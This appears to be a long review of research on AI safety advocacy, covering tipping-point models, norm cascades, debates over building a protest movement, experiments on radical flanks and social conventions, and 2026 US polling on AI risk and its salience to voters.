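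In the simulations, groups of 1,000 reached full participation within about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, because they had bigger gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might join by mistake. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that organisers of small groups should make sure the instigators turn up, whereas organisers of large ones should raise general enthusiasm and be patient. The heads of the frontier developers are a small group, so if the one who would have gone second has just lost the job, there may be nobody else to go second. Advocates who address a whole profession can worry less about any single person, but its members must still be fairly willing on average, since participation in the simulations fell as the average threshold rose.

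These results come from simulations in which everyone can see everyone else. An engineer at one company may not know that 500 engineers elsewhere have quietly refused similar work. This is a reason to publicise refusals, and perhaps to prefer a signed petition to a private resignation. Granovetter's paper contained no empirical test of the model, although researchers have since run laboratory experiments on tipping points.

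### Opinions that people keep quiet

People sometimes express opinions in public that they don't hold in private, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. In his account, they weigh the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for speaking honestly. An unpopular government can look secure for years because each citizen hears only what others say in public. If a small event leads a few people to speak honestly, it becomes safer for others to do the same, and the government's apparent support can disappear in weeks. This kind of rapid shift, when people find that others share a view they had kept quiet, is called a preference cascade.

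Macy and Evtushenko list preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their real views in public, among the explanations scholars have offered for the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union. It explains why such events surprise nearly everyone, including many participants. But because those views are hidden, it is not much use for predicting such events, and an advocate who expects a cascade next year can always claim that supporters exist but haven't yet spoken up.

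The idea fits AI companies better than it fits the general public. An employee who doubts that the work is safe could lose a salary, friends on the team, and perhaps a visa by saying so. If many colleagues have the same doubts, a few candid conversations could change what the whole office considers acceptable to say. Members of the public have less reason to hide their views, since telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast carries no risk.

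According to 80,000 Hours, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them." A preference cascade would not necessarily raise the issue's salience, since people may learn that all their neighbours are worried too and still vote on other issues. But some people may give the issue little attention because nobody around them mentions it.

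80,000 Hours hopes norms will change across society, and reports that attitudes are already shifting greatly as more people speak up. Observers saw broadly the same thing in autumn 2026. It advises readers to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly what they think, because people look to those they trust when judging which views are sensible. It also warns that bot farms on social media make support for the AI race look larger than it is, though it doesn't know who pays for them. If the bots do mislead journalists and officials, the effect is like the one Kuran describes, in which people misjudge what others believe, except that the cause is bots rather than frightened citizens hiding their views.

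Much of this broad appeal is aimed at politicians. 80,000 Hours thinks they fear public opinion, and most of all fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. The US government could stop the race with little difficulty if that were truly its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the necessary machines come from a handful of factories. So even this appeal depends on a small number of officials deciding to stop the race, and the public's role is to make them want to.

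### From a few campaigners to a habit

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998 that international norms develop in three stages. A norm first emerges when a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough governments have done so, the norm cascades, and others adopt it largely because they want to belong to the group of respectable states, even without much pressure at home. Finally, people internalise the norm, which means they stop arguing about it and follow it out of habit, as most countries now do with women's right to vote.

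Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely came before about a third of states had adopted it. They added that some states matter much more than others, because the norm would achieve little without them. This is important for AI because sixty countries with no frontier developers could condemn superintelligence without slowing its development, although they might make the United States or China less comfortable about continuing. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that a middle power could legitimise the issue for others by declaring it a national emergency.

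The stages also suggest that advocates need different arguments as a norm spreads. They have to persuade people with reasons while the norm is emerging, but during a cascade they can point to what others have done. A norm against building superintelligence is at best in the first stage, since governments have barely begun to adopt it and its supporters still have to explain what superintelligence is. It may never reach the second. The theory's best-known examples are norms that succeeded, and campaigns that failed in the first stage leave much less of a record.

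In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Stephen Casper disputes the idea that humanity will secure its future, or fail to, at one critical moment. He argues that transformative technologies have always spread, so some of the people with powerful AI will eventually be malicious or reckless. He compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have practically solved the technical problem of making it reliably produce energy or destroy cities as its users wish, but the world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He therefore wants AI safety advocates to build up governments' capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters, and to expect the struggle never to end.

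If Casper is right, a good decision by ten company leaders would not be worth much, because an eleventh would come along who hadn't made it. Two readers of his essay raised serious objections. Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that institutions can't require good practice until someone has invented it. The other reader thought AI would change every institution beyond recognition within a few decades at most. On that view, a norm that takes forty years to become a habit would arrive too late, and quick decisions by a few people might be the only ones that matter.

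### Outside pressure as a help to insiders

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an indefinite global pause on frontier AI, argued in 2023 that the AI safety field was using only half of the available tactics, because it had plenty of insiders and hardly anyone applying pressure from outside. She had previously worked in animal advocacy, where groups use both approaches. The Good Food Institute praises the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a start-up that makes meat without slaughter, while the Humane League attacks the same company on social media. These attacks give Tyson more reason to listen to the polite campaigners.

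Elmore thinks the same would happen with AI. Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities depend on the companies that make them for access, and have to worry about losing it. She suggests that if the public distrusted these companies enough, the companies might beg outsiders to evaluate their models. Public pressure could also reverse the burden of proof, so that developers had to show a system was safe instead of critics having to show it was dangerous.

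She also answers the complaint that public campaigners' requests aren't detailed enough. She argues that legislatures will decide the details anyway, so advocates need only make the law's purpose clear and show that people support it. "Pause AI" is short, and she thinks it is hard to misinterpret in a harmful way, while a crowd that demanded "aligned AI" might get almost anything.

She worries most about politicisation. She imagines that if Donald Trump took up the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents might reject the idea overnight. To prevent this, she proposes a broad coalition that no party can claim.

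### The case against building a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, worries about a broad coalition. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he says he thinks the public already supports regulation and that deliberate attempts to organise this support will probably damage it.

His first reason is that the right policy keeps changing. Which laws would reduce risk depends on, for example, how competitive Chinese models are and how companies split computing power between training a model and running it. A movement built around the GPT-4 threshold of the March 2023 letter, or around a limit of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, would now be defending an unworkable request, and its members would tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can point to the number of deaths when they move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a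 fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even be harmful, such as when companies stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally.

This argument is strongest against demands that contain a number. A demand that nobody build superintelligence until it is safe, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's letter later that year, won't become outdated when the next model comes out. Leicht had observed that the movement lacked any single goal as ambitious as Brexit, and the letter more or less supplied one. But vague demands also have a drawback, on which Leicht disagrees directly with Elmore. A politician who hears only that people want AI regulation can satisfy them with a law that does little for safety. In Leicht's view, a movement helps with a particular policy only if its members would plausibly reward politicians for that policy.

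He also expects other causes to take over the movement. Few people will join because of an intricate argument about loss of control, so organisers will recruit by appealing to concerns about jobs and the environment, or to dislike of technology companies. These causes are easier to campaign on and may end up determining what the movement asks for. That may not bother an organiser who shares them, but one who cares mainly about extinction could spend years building a movement that no longer works to prevent it.

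Leicht also argues that politicians care about whether the 5,000 people in a campaign group represent a much larger mood, not about their 5,000 votes. In 2025, 99 US senators voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He believes that populist opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, helped persuade them because it looked genuine. If funders had visibly organised it, supporters of the moratorium could have called it astroturf, or manufactured support made to look like a grassroots movement.

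The Senate vote shows that opposition can work without a safety movement behind it, but Leicht's account of how organisers would have spoiled it is a guess that the vote does not confirm. Organisers can also reduce the risk that opposition looks manufactured. 80,000 Hours, for example, tells readers to write to their representatives in their own words and warns that form letters count for much less. An organisation that encourages people to express a view they really hold isn't manufacturing opposition, though an opponent may still say it is.

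Leicht also worries that the public will blame expert advocates for whatever protesters do, a form of the radical flank effect that researchers have tested experimentally. He recommends organisations that can speak for a specific group on a specific issue. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Artists could organise around copyright, and workers around employment. Such groups would have little to say about extinction, but they would provide "cloud cover and political muscle" in particular fights. That may be enough to pass a transparency law, though surely not a ban on superintelligence.

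### Blunt pressure and careful companies

Responding to Grace's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also objected that pressure to slow down may fall mostly on developers who care about safety. If the public demanded limits on the computing power of companies trying to build AGI, the limits might bind companies that use that term and employ safety teams, but miss a careless company that considers AGI a fantasy and claims to be building powerful tools. The careless company would then catch up.

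Stigma could change who works in AI, even without any law. Miller notes that researchers in fields with a bad reputation have self-selected for disagreeableness and thick skins. If the same happened in AI, the people who minded being thought reckless would leave first, and those who remained would be the least likely to listen to the next objection.

Grace responds to worries about badly aimed pressure by arguing that obstruction takes little discernment. She makes this point about ignorant regulators and thinks it applies to public opposition too. Opponents of genetic engineering, for example, have seriously held it back without understanding how it works, simply by disliking anything near it. She tentatively expects broad opposition to things near AI to slow AI overall, even if it is poorly aimed.

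Grace's reply is a reasonable answer to Leicht if delay is the goal, because a movement that wandered from extinction to jobs to data centres might still make AI slower and more expensive to build. It is a weaker answer to Shah, who is concerned about the order in which companies reach superhuman AI. If opposition slows the careful companies by two years and the careless ones by one, progress is slower on average, but the careless companies gain a year on the careful ones. The reply works against Shah only if opposition slows all companies fairly evenly, or if the careful companies wouldn't have made much difference. Grace leans towards the latter, since she doubts that the values of the people who switch on a superhuman AI matter much.

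The reply also doesn't work for an advocate who wants a specific safeguard. Somebody has to build the safeguard, and Grace herself says that speeding up a particular thing might require understanding it. An angry public can make a company cancel a product, but it is unlikely to make the company test whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching, because few members of the public know such a test exists. The company might even cut the safety team's access to advanced models so it could tell reporters that it had stopped working on dangerous AI.

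Poorly chosen obstruction can also create danger later. Shah and Elmore both discuss overhang, the gap that opens if a rule limits computing power while researchers keep improving their methods. When the rule ends, or someone breaks it, a developer could apply several years of better methods to much more computing power and get a sudden jump in ability. Elmore still favours a pause because she expects the benefit of the extra time to outweigh this danger. But her suggestions for managing the danger, such as raising the limit on a schedule, require a lot of judgment.

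### Who is responsible when everyone is addressed

If an advocate asks a minister to sign something and the minister refuses, it is clear who refused. When an appeal to society fails, there is no such person. In Granovetter's example of a crowd that fails to riot, 99 people remain bystanders because nobody has a threshold of 1, meaning nobody would join after seeing just one person riot. Each bystander acts sensibly by their own lights, so it would be odd to blame any of them. Grace's irritation with loose talk of what "we" should do also applies here, because "society must wake up" gives a reader no specific action to take.

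80,000 Hours divides its appeal into small jobs and tells readers to pick one and start this week. Someone might explain their worries in a group chat where people find them credible, or visit a representative, make one specific request and ask for a reply. The reply matters because it shows whether that politician has taken a position or avoided one. According to surveys that 80,000 Hours cites, over 90% of US congressional staff say that a constituent's visit or personal email would help to sway an undecided member. These are the staff's own reports, and they may be flattering their constituents, but the advice gives an individual something definite to try.

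Stigma assigns blame, but not necessarily to the people who deserve it. Miller forecasts that moral disgust will spread along the supply chain to caterers, janitors and office temps, and that landlords will refuse to rent to AI researchers. A janitor has no influence over which AI models a company trains, and may find it much harder than a researcher to change jobs. The company's owner, who could stop the project, can probably ignore the disapproval longest.

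Casper's programme would depend less on chance. A government office with the staff to inspect AI companies has a duty to inspect them, and a company under a transparency law has to publish what it knows. If either fails, voters and journalists can find out which one did. But a legislature would have to impose these duties first, so someone would still have to persuade its members.

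## Experiments on persuasion, protest and the spread of norms

At least one experiment has tested whether telling legislators what their constituents think changes how they vote. In summer 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the state legislature. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted.

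Recorded votes are better evidence of influence than questionnaire answers. Butler and Nickerson picked the legislators at random, so party or ideology probably doesn't explain the difference. But the experiment covered one state, one session and a familiar subject. Legislators who vote on budgets every year may defer to voters about spending more quickly than about superintelligence, because many voters couldn't define it. The votes also don't show whether any legislator's own opinion changed.

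The other legislators were less likely to follow their constituents' opinions. So public opinion may have much less effect on a law until somebody tells politicians what it is, preferably district by district. This is risky for advocates, because a legislator who learns that the district dislikes an AI law could turn against it.

Legislators talk to one another, so some of the survey results may have reached the half that wasn't sent them. Comparing the two halves would then understate the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large once he counted this second-hand information. He withdrew that conclusion in a 2016 correction because a coding error had made his analysis treat all legislators as equally close in ideology. After he fixed the error, there was too little evidence to conclude that second-hand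 information had changed anyone's vote. ControlAI therefore shouldn't count on the parliamentarians it briefs to pass its message to their colleagues.

### Which warnings about AI people find compelling

If legislators respond to voters, advocates need to know which warnings voters respond to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

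Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. The theme ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they asked people to choose between messages and did not count signatures or letters. The choices yield only relative scores, so one of the 18 messages would come top even if none of them would get anyone to sign anything. The study also had no comparison group that read nothing about AI, so the scores don't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The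 most compelling theme may therefore not produce the most letters to Congress.

Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what an advocate could say. One mental health message, about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real, scored so poorly that it lowered the whole theme's score. People picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Better-written messages might likewise have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not enough to overtake jobs.

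A message with a low average score can also be the one that persuades the people an advocate most needs. Suppose a warning about extinction has no effect on 49 people in 50 but persuades the fiftieth to give up a career to work on the problem. It would rank near the bottom in this test, but a movement that needs a few people to act first, as in Granovetter's threshold model, might still prefer it to a message that everyone finds mildly persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, and that its members are unusual in this. The ranking is therefore more useful to an advocate trying to win over most voters than to one looking for volunteers.

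The researchers explain the result by arguing that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that nothing in ordinary life resembles an AI takeover. All three ideas have support from psychology, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these factors affect responses to warnings about AI. They also hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to laws that reduce catastrophic risk. A law prompted by suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, could require independent audits and safety tests before a model's release, but they admit that it could also stop at an age limit for chatbots. An advocate who cares mainly about extinction needs that anger to produce laws that reduce catastrophic risk, and a test of which messages people prefer can't show whether it would.

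Two older tests are now mainly of historical interest because their participants were judging warnings about much weaker AI systems than those in use today. The Existential Risk Observatory tested media items about AI on the public in 2023, and Gates and Burns tested how machine learning researchers responded to reading material.

### What militants do to moderates

Some advocates would rather protest than refine their messages. The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates. Militants might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might give the whole movement a bad name. Leicht fears that protesters will discredit expert advocates in this second way.

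Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In the first, 1,116 people, recruited as an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that its members had blocked traffic and thrown the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over streets and meat trucks, and that some advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

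Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 on a seven-point scale among people who first read about peaceful activists, and 5.25 among those who read about militants. The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. This time the militants damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and stated willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose from 48.9 to 53.1.

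These effects are small, with support for the moderates rising by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. In a random pair of participants, one from each condition, the one who had read about militants would give the moderates the higher rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the militants made no difference. The militants also lost more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, violent tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times what the moderate group gained.

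Simpson and colleagues varied the first group's demands separately from its tactics. In the climate experiment, some participants read that the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others read that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The extreme demand didn't significantly change any rating of the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, an extreme demand made participants identify somewhat more with the moderate group but didn't significantly increase their support for it.

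Some AI safety advocates hope that calling for a ban on superintelligence will make a transparency law look modest. The experiments give that idea little support, at least when it comes to the popularity of the group behind the modest request. Other people's violence and vandalism did help the moderates. But AI protests have mostly involved gatherings and hunger strikes, which are much milder than throwing stones at employees' cars, so they might produce a smaller effect or none.

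The design also favoured a positive result, as the researchers say. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast hard to miss. Someone who hears from a moderate months after seeing militants on the news might remember only that activists of this kind are dangerous. Nobody in the experiment tried to make participants conflate the two groups, as a company's lobbyists easily could.

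### Later results on radical flanks

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a larger experiment that found no such benefit. The experiment used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens and compared a control condition with four kinds of protest: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were greater when the protest was more extreme, and a more moderate climate group did not benefit.

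The French result conflicts with Simpson and colleagues' experiments, which found no loss of support for climate policy. It is closer to three earlier American experiments in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, where extreme tactics made people identify less with a movement and support its cause less. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists with no sign of harm to the wider movement. On this evidence, militants reliably make themselves unpopular, but it isn't clear whether they also damage their cause.

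How moderates speak about radicals may explain some of the disagreement. *They're going too far*, a preprint on 1,407 Austrian adults, found that a radical flank increased support for moderate climate activists only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals instead of endorsing them. An AI policy organisation that applied this finding would publicly criticise any protester who damaged a data centre. That might please the public but lose the organisation friends among the protesters.

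Sympathy for the cause may matter too. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people in Britain read an invented news article about a protest over a university's plan to cut sustainable catering, and 455 people in the United States read one about a protest against fracking. The radicals increased support for the moderates in the British study. In the American study, they only reduced support for themselves, and people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

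Evidence from real protests is no clearer. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polls showing that support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% before a wave of protests by the British group Just Stop Oil in 2022 to 53.7% afterwards. The fund has helped pay for many such protest groups, so it has an interest in the result, and other events could have contributed to the rise. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, think surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent". Their own research found that Just Stop Oil hadn't turned the public against Britain's climate policies.

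*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) looked at how long any effect lasts. It used a language model, checked against human readers, to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. After a month with more coverage of the militant group Last Generation, articles were more favourable than expected to the moderate group Fridays for Future. So were comments in left-leaning outlets, but comments in right-leaning outlets were less favourable. Over longer periods the gains disappeared, and comments in left-leaning outlets became less favourable than expected. The study was observational, and people who comment on news articles are not typical citizens, but the results suggest that a survey taken just after reading could miss most of what happens later.

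All these studies measured public or press opinion, so they don't test Elmore's claim that outside attacks make companies more willing to listen to polite campaigners. A chief executive could become more willing to listen even if the public disliked both the attackers and the polite campaigners.

### How large a minority can change a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many committed people it takes to replace an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within each group looked at a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a single name.

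The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and always used a different name. In the five groups where these people made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

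The theory behind the experiment explains how such a small difference can matter. Each participant remembers about the last 12 encounters and uses whichever name would have matched more often. If a quarter of a participant's partners use the new name, there is about a 1.4% chance that at least seven of the last 12 did. If only 15% use it, the chance is 20 times smaller, about 0.07%. (These two figures follow from the rule but are not in the paper.) Anyone who meets that many users of the new name switches to it, which makes it slightly more common for everyone else. If the minority is large enough, people switch to the new name faster than they switch back.

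The experiment is good evidence that conventions of this sort have a tipping point, because it used random assignment and real payments, and its successes and failures split cleanly. However, ten groups is a small sample. Centola and colleagues say that 25% should not be taken as universal. In their model the threshold rises when people have longer memories, and earlier theories had put it anywhere from 10% to 40%.

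The 25% figure also refers to people who never give in. The researchers' helpers kept using the new name however often they failed to match, and they didn't mind losing. Even if a quarter of a company's engineers say in a survey that they disapprove of a project, most of that quarter may keep working on it.

### When following the new norm costs money

Participants in the naming experiment only wanted to match each other and had no reason to prefer one name to another. An AI company that delays a model for safety testing, by contrast, loses sales whatever other companies do. A small extension of the game shows how much this difference matters.

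Suppose that matching one's partner is worth 1 more than failing to match, and let *q* be the share of other people using the new convention. Sticking with the old convention is worth 1 − *q* and switching is worth *q*, so switching is better once *q* is above one half. Suppose the old convention also brings an extra profit, *b*, whatever one's partner does. Sticking with it is then worth 1 − *q* + *b*, and switching is better only when *q* is above (1 + *b*)/2. If *b* is 0.5, more than three quarters of the others have to switch first. If *b* is 1 or more, switching is never better, even if everyone else has already switched.

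Centola and colleagues also simulated people who are biased towards the established convention, and found that a committed minority needed to be only slightly larger to overcome the bias. That is encouraging if engineers are merely attached to their habits, but it is little help if *b* is large, as it would be for a company that could lose billions in revenue by waiting. The profit may even grow as others hold back, because the last company still building would have the market to itself. Grace's game has this problem whenever the players think the risk is low.

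Companies also have bosses, whereas everyone in the naming game had equal power and met the others at random. If a quarter of a company's staff refuse to work on a project, the chief executive may move it to another team. The company can also replace employees who object, which the groups in the naming game could not do.

The experiment is a better guide to norms that require little sacrifice. If a research team habitually asked for safety test results before discussing a launch date, a new member might do the same just to fit in. If five people in a team of 20 always asked, the others might start asking too. For norms that require more sacrifice, advocates would have to change the payoffs. A law that imposed the same testing on every company would reduce *b*, and so would customers who refused to buy untested models. A committed minority of employees might help bring about either change,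 but the naming experiment doesn't show that such a minority would be enough without these changes.

### Agreement, action and lasting belief

The experiments covered different audiences and also measured very different things.

| Experiment | Audience | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and Nickerson | New Mexico legislators | Votes in a special session |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | US public | Which messages people found most and least compelling |
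| Simpson and colleagues | US public | Stated support and willingness to act, just after reading |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | French public | Stated support and willingness to join |
| Centola and colleagues | People recruited online | Names used in a game for money |

Only the legislators took actions that had consequences outside the experiment. The participants in the naming game acted for money, but only within the game. No study in the table required people to rank AI against rent or healthcare, so none of the results shows that a message or a protest made an issue a higher priority. The results also don't show that any belief lasted for months.

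The table doesn't show that legislators are easier to influence than the public. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators information directly relevant to their jobs just before a vote, while Simpson and colleagues asked ordinary people about fictional groups. A fairer comparison would give both audiences the same argument about AI and look for an action that each could take.

Researchers can measure action by the public too. Testori's *Do Words Matter* (2026) reports two experiments on media coverage of climate activism, in which 555 and 1,907 participants could donate real money to a climate cause. Researchers testing messages about AI could also give participants a chance to donate, then contact them again six months later. An organisation that briefs legislators could learn even more at little expense. ControlAI, for example, could draw lots to decide which parliamentarians to brief first,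 then compare their public statements with those of members not yet briefed.

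## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

People may do nothing about AI risk because they haven't heard of it, don't believe in it, or care more about something else. Advocates have to address these gaps in awareness, agreement and priority in different ways. Someone who has never heard that AI might escape human control needs information, while someone who has heard it and thinks it is nonsense needs evidence. A voter who already believes it but votes on grocery prices needs neither, though an accident in the news or a candidate who promises to do something about AI might change that voter's priorities.

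### What Americans already think

Most Americans have noticed AI. In June 2026, Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about it, and 48% answered "a lot", 36% "some" and 6% nothing at all. The firm did not choose its participants at random, but the result is plausible.

People who have heard of AI may not have heard that it might kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. People can know about a danger without looking it up, so this is only weak evidence that few have heard of the extinction risk.

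Most of the public already agrees with the advocates that AI is developing too fast. The best recent poll is of 2,140 adults, interviewed on 24–28 September 2026, from a panel that NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, recruits at random. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% thought the pace about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

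Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm, had asked online panels a similar question earlier in the year. In its *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), only 57% said AI was moving too fast. But 15% were unsure, whereas nearly everyone in the NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Excluding the unsure raises Blue Rose's figure to 67%, so the two polls roughly agree.

Wording can matter much more than that. When Blue Rose asked people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about "the future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society, only 18% were. The share of pessimists hardly changed, at 41% and 39%. An AI company could therefore accurately cite the first question to show that optimists outnumber pessimists, and its critics could cite the second to show the opposite.

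Polls also show large majorities in favour of regulating AI. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. By autumn 2026, nearly three-quarters of voters said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). A Quinnipiac analyst described the alternative as a more "go, go, go" candidate. Few people object to guardrails in the abstract, and the question didn't mention anything they might have to give up. Shor's firm set a harder test by raising the risk from China before asking, and he reports that large majorities in both parties still wanted immediate government action.

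In October 2026 Shor reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". The advocacy group Guardrails Action polled more than 3,000 likely voters with Data for Progress and got similar results. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), 65% in Iowa, 61% in Michigan and 60% in Ohio agreed that AI could eventually pose such a risk.

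The words "could" and "eventually" make these statements easy to accept. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could agree with both. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several studies in which the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely, although about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. So the public seems to agree that AI is risky and that companies should be careful, but may not consider extinction a serious prospect.

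According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Meanwhile, concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. This is the beginning of the politicisation that Elmore feared, but it is still limited. In the NORC poll, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats.

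### How highly people rank AI

In June 2025 researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

AI's importance to voters has since risen in the United States. Blue Rose's slides from early 2026 ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. By October it was 22nd, about level with crime, according to a post by Shor that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter, thezvi. Shor said that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation was in the news, as in the previous year.

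*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the Blue Rose report as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. The report's last slide does present a test of which videos about AI increase support for Democrats. This is a good reason to distrust the report's advice on slogans, but less reason to doubt its ranking of issues, because other pollsters also find AI in the lower half of the list. AI came 11th of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

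Polls from around the November midterm elections seem to differ widely on how much voters cared about AI data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) compares an NBC News poll, in which almost nobody named data centres as the country's top issue, with exit polls in which most voters called them a crucial or major factor in their vote.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
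|---|---|---|
| Shor's October ranking | AI's importance among 39 issues | 22nd |
| Pew Research Center, October | Whether AI was very important to their vote | 44% said yes |
| NBC News, October, in Reason | The single most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Exit polls, November, in Reason | Whether data centres were a factor in their vote | More than half said crucial or major |

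Much of the difference comes from how many issues a person could choose. Voters who have to name one issue will usually name the economy, even if AI comes a close second, while those who go through a list can call nearly everything important. In the exit polls that CBS News (2026) published, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, so "more than half" is a fairly modest result.

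The debate over data centres is also only partly about AI safety. According to *Reason*, voters' main concern is that the centres will raise electricity prices. The two subjects overlap, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre nearby. But a company could satisfy many of these voters by building its next data centre in another county and training the same model there.

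### A thousand voters

A majority can favour slowing AI even if the issue decides very few votes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, 640 think AI is moving too fast, the same share as in the NORC poll. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, so some 700 of the 1,000 would be thinking mainly about one of those two issues. The example assumes that AI is the top issue for just 30 of the 640.

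Suppose one candidate promises to slow AI down, and 20 of the 30 were already going to vote for that candidate because of party or the economy. The promise wins the other ten. It may also lose one or two of the about 80 voters who think AI is moving too slowly.

If an advocate persuades another 100 people that AI is moving too fast, and the proportions stay the same, the candidate gains one or two votes. If the advocate instead gets 100 of the people who already agree to treat AI as their top issue, the candidate gains about 33. Since 64% already agree, most of the remaining votes would come from getting people who agree to give the issue higher priority.

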